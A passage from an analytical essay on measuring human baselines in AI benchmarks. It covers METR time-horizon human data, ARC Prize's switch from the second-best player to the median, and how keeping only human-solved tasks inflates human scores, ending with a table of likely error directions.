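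If that correction and ErnestScribbler's were both right, they would roughly cancel out by chance, but they might not for a different set of tasks. Many of the long tasks also have no human times to correct. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

The paperwork team could reduce the problem by paying its advisers for their time even if they fail, and by asking anyone who stops why they did. It could then report how many succeeded and how long they took, such as "two of five advisers finished, in 2 and 4 hours", which is more informative than an average of 2.8 or 5.3 hours.

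### Comparing models with people's own reliability

The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes instead using the failed attempts to find the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's contractors. The contractors succeeded less than half the time on long tasks, so a model could miss METR's 50% standard and still be more reliable than they were.

It uses the curves that METR fitted to people's and models' results. In these, the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

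Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₂ of the task's length in minutes))

For people, a is 2.55 and b is −0.39. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, they are 4.1 and −0.58. A higher a means more success on very short tasks, and a b further below zero means a faster decline. The curves give approximately these results:

| Task length | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 56% | 66% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
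| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

GPT-5's ordinary time horizon was 2.3 hours, but the model matched or beat the contractors on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. The horizon measured against contractors doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary one doubled every 6.8 months.

This seems the right comparison for judging whether a model has overtaken these particular people, but it is extremely sensitive to errors in the human data. For Claude Opus 4.5, also from 2025, the post calculates a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The model's reliability declined with task length at almost the same rate as people's (b was −0.40 for the model and −0.38 for people), and when two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either can move their crossing point a long way. If people had succeeded on half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the model's horizon would have been 36 minutes.

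The post acknowledges this and concludes that METR needs better human data. Its comparison counts a contractor who abandoned a task to earn more on another one as a human failure, which makes people look less reliable than they would be if they had a good reason to finish. It also uses METR's task lengths, which still come from successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues would have expected people paid for up to eight hours to have a time horizon of around eight hours, but they measured an hour and a half. Nobody knows how much of that difference is due to the payment scheme, and until someone does, people's measured reliability is a weak standard for long tasks.

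### Which human the model has to beat

Even with perfect data on every participant, evaluators have to choose one figure to represent human performance, and that choice can determine whether an AI system scores above or below humans. In 2026, for example, ARC Prize switched its human baseline for each ARC-AGI-3 level from the second-best player to the median.

ARC Prize gives luck as the main reason. On at least one level, players could not work out the best route from the start, and after an unlucky early choice they could no longer finish in the fewest possible actions. The second-best player was often someone who had guessed well.

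Suppose seven people complete a level in 20, 24, 36, 42, 48, 60 and 90 actions, and a model needs 40. If the score were simply the human count divided by the model's, the model would get 60% against the second-best player, well below human level, and 105% against the median, slightly above it.

Changing the baseline from the second-best player's action count to the median does not always make the standard easier. If only two people complete a level, in 50 and 90 actions, the old baseline is 90 and the new one is 70, which is harder to match. With three finishers, the two baselines are the same. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people reached the end, so the new baseline should be no easier than the old one on the final levels of those games.

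ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who was far ahead on every level but one still ended up below 100% overall. For example, if a game has five equally weighted levels and a player's scores before the limit are 120% on four and 50% on the fifth, her average is 90% under the old limit and 102% under the new one. This seems fairer, but it makes 100% harder to interpret. ARC Prize describes a model with that score as having matched or beaten the median on every level, but it could have fallen behind on some and made up for it on others.

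The two changes together raised scores by only about half a point. This is unsurprising because the models at launch scored below 1%, and an easier standard does not help a model that rarely completes a level. The choice of reference human will matter more for models that regularly finish the games.

The human level on ARC-AGI-2 is disputed. Some put it at 100%, because at least two people solved each task, and others at the average person's score, which is 53% or less. The forum post that challenged the 100% figure also cites two other averages from ARC Prize's material: 75% in the technical paper, which seems to include many easier practice tasks, and 60% on the website. A model that scored 70% would be far below the 100% figure, slightly below 75%, and above both 60% and 53%.

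Both the 100% and the 53% can be correct. If nine people try each task and each independently has a 53% chance of solving it, at least two of them will solve it almost 99% of the time. A group can therefore solve nearly every task even though its typical member fails nearly half of them. The post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% alone.

A standard based on "at least two people" also gets easier to meet as more people try. If a quarter of the public can solve a task, at least two people will succeed about 70% of the time in a group of nine and 98% of the time in a group of 20. The public ARC-AGI-3 game lp85 had 54 attempts and 15 successes, while most of the other public games had 10 to 14 attempts. The average does not rise this way as the group grows, so it is better for comparing a single model with a single person.

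### Keeping the tasks that people solved

Benchmark makers often discard the tasks that people fail. ARC Prize dropped or revised ARC-AGI-3 games that proved too hard. METR removed five of its original 71 shortest tasks because more than one person had failed each of them. Removing such tasks is sensible if the aim is to show that people can do the remaining ones, but it also raises the human score.

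Selection bias works the same way for tasks as for people. Here p is a task's chance of staying in the benchmark, and y is the human score on it. Tasks that people usually solve are more likely to stay, so the covariance between p and y is positive.

Luck alone can produce much of the increase. Suppose every question is equally hard, and each person has an 80% chance of solving each one. The team gives each question to four people and keeps those that at least three solve. About 82% of the questions stay, and the human score on them is 87.5%. The remaining questions are no easier than the discarded ones, so four new people would average 80% on them.

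Hard tasks can also pass by luck. Under ARC Prize's rule, a task that only one person in ten can solve has a 23% chance of passing if nine people try it. For ARC-AGI-2, more than 300 candidate tasks had fewer than two successful solvers, so some of the others probably passed narrowly.

*Humanity's First Exam* applied the "three of four" rule in November 2026. Participants worked at their own pace with pen and paper or a plain text pad, and without calculators, web search or AI, to match the models' conditions.

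Kelly and colleagues removed questions in two steps, and the first accounts for the whole rise in human accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8%. It dropped the 64 of 315 candidate questions that people had found hardest, which they had answered correctly only 39% of the time. Of the 251 that passed, 159 had four correct answers and 92 had three, which works out at 90.8% accuracy. The later audit removed another 115 questions, leaving 136, and did not change human accuracy.

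The reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to the people who gave them, not to faults in the questions. For example, four people were asked about an event that never happened, and three of them named a real treaty. A human baseline is supposed to include ordinary mistakes like these, so they are not a reason to drop those questions.

The filter also affected which skills the benchmark tests. People did worst on mathematical and reasoning questions (76% and 77%) and best on visual ones (84%), while the models did best on mathematical questions and worst on visual ones. The filter therefore tends to remove questions that are hard for people but easy for models. The two steps eliminated three of the original 23 categories, including calculations with dates. Even among the remaining questions, models averaged higher on those that one person missed (93%) than on those that all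 four people solved (89%).

The other entry requirement also favoured people. A question could become a candidate only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, which excluded questions that all five got right every time.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the final benchmark correctly on a single try, compared with 90.8% for people on the original questions. Kelly and colleagues do not compare these scores, and the models also answered reworded versions of the questions. The selection should have helped the people, so it can't explain the models' lead. If people had been ahead by six points, the selection would have been an obvious explanation.

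The best remedy is to choose the questions with one group of people and measure human performance with another. For *Humanity's First Exam*, four new people per question would give 544 answers. At a minute and a half each, the answers would take less than 14 hours and cost about £200 at the paperwork team's rate. The new score would probably fall between 80.3% and 90.8%.

### The likely direction of each error

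The size of these errors is usually unknown, but their direction is often predictable. The table gives the likely effect on the human score and when that effect would reverse. A report should also describe the test conditions, since Kang and colleagues found that these alone could determine which models beat people.

| Limit | Likely error | When it reverses | What a report must state |
|---|---|---|---|
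| Able and interested people volunteer more often | Human score too high | The ablest people are too busy, as with some experts | The intended population, how many people the team invited, how many accepted, and their ages and schooling |
| People decline after learning about the AI comparison | Unclear, and probably small | It depends on whether those who leave would have scored above or below the rest | What people knew beforehand, and how many left at that point |
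| Low or flat pay | Too low, because people rush | The people who accept low pay are practised test-takers | Pay, bonuses, and the time people really took |
| Strict attention checks | Too high, if tired or struggling people fail them | The checks catch fast, able readers | How many people each rule removed, and the average with and without them |
| Long sessions | Too low, because people tire | Practice outweighs fatigue, or struggling people drop out | Session length, breaks, question order, and how many people left |
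| Testers who are new to the job | Human times too long | The team recruits unusually fast people | Experience with this kind of task, and how the team chose the testers |
| Refusal to work without AI | Unclear | It depends on whether those who refuse are unusually able or out of practice | How many refused, which tasks they held back, and how often participants normally use AI |
| Secret use of AI | Too high | The chatbot is worse at the task than people are | The rules, the checks, and how many people the team suspected |
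| Parental permission | Too high, if better-off families agree more often | Unfamiliar devices or restlessness lower the scores of the children tested | The share of parents who agreed, where the test took place, and who was in the room |
| Opting out of disturbing material | Too low, if people with relevant experience leave | Those who leave would have done worse than the rest | The warning, and how many people skipped each item |
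| Timing only successful attempts | Tasks look too short, so models look weaker | Noise or researchers' estimates exaggerate the longest tasks | Every attempt, when and why people stopped, and which times are estimates |
| Keeping only tasks that people solved | Too high | The discarded tasks had wrong answer keys, which had made the original score too low | Human scores before and after the filter, and whether new people took the final version |
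| Using the best person, or "anyone", as the reference human | Human level well above the typical person | Very few people finish, so even the second-best is slow | The mean, the median and the best score, and how many people tried and finished each task |
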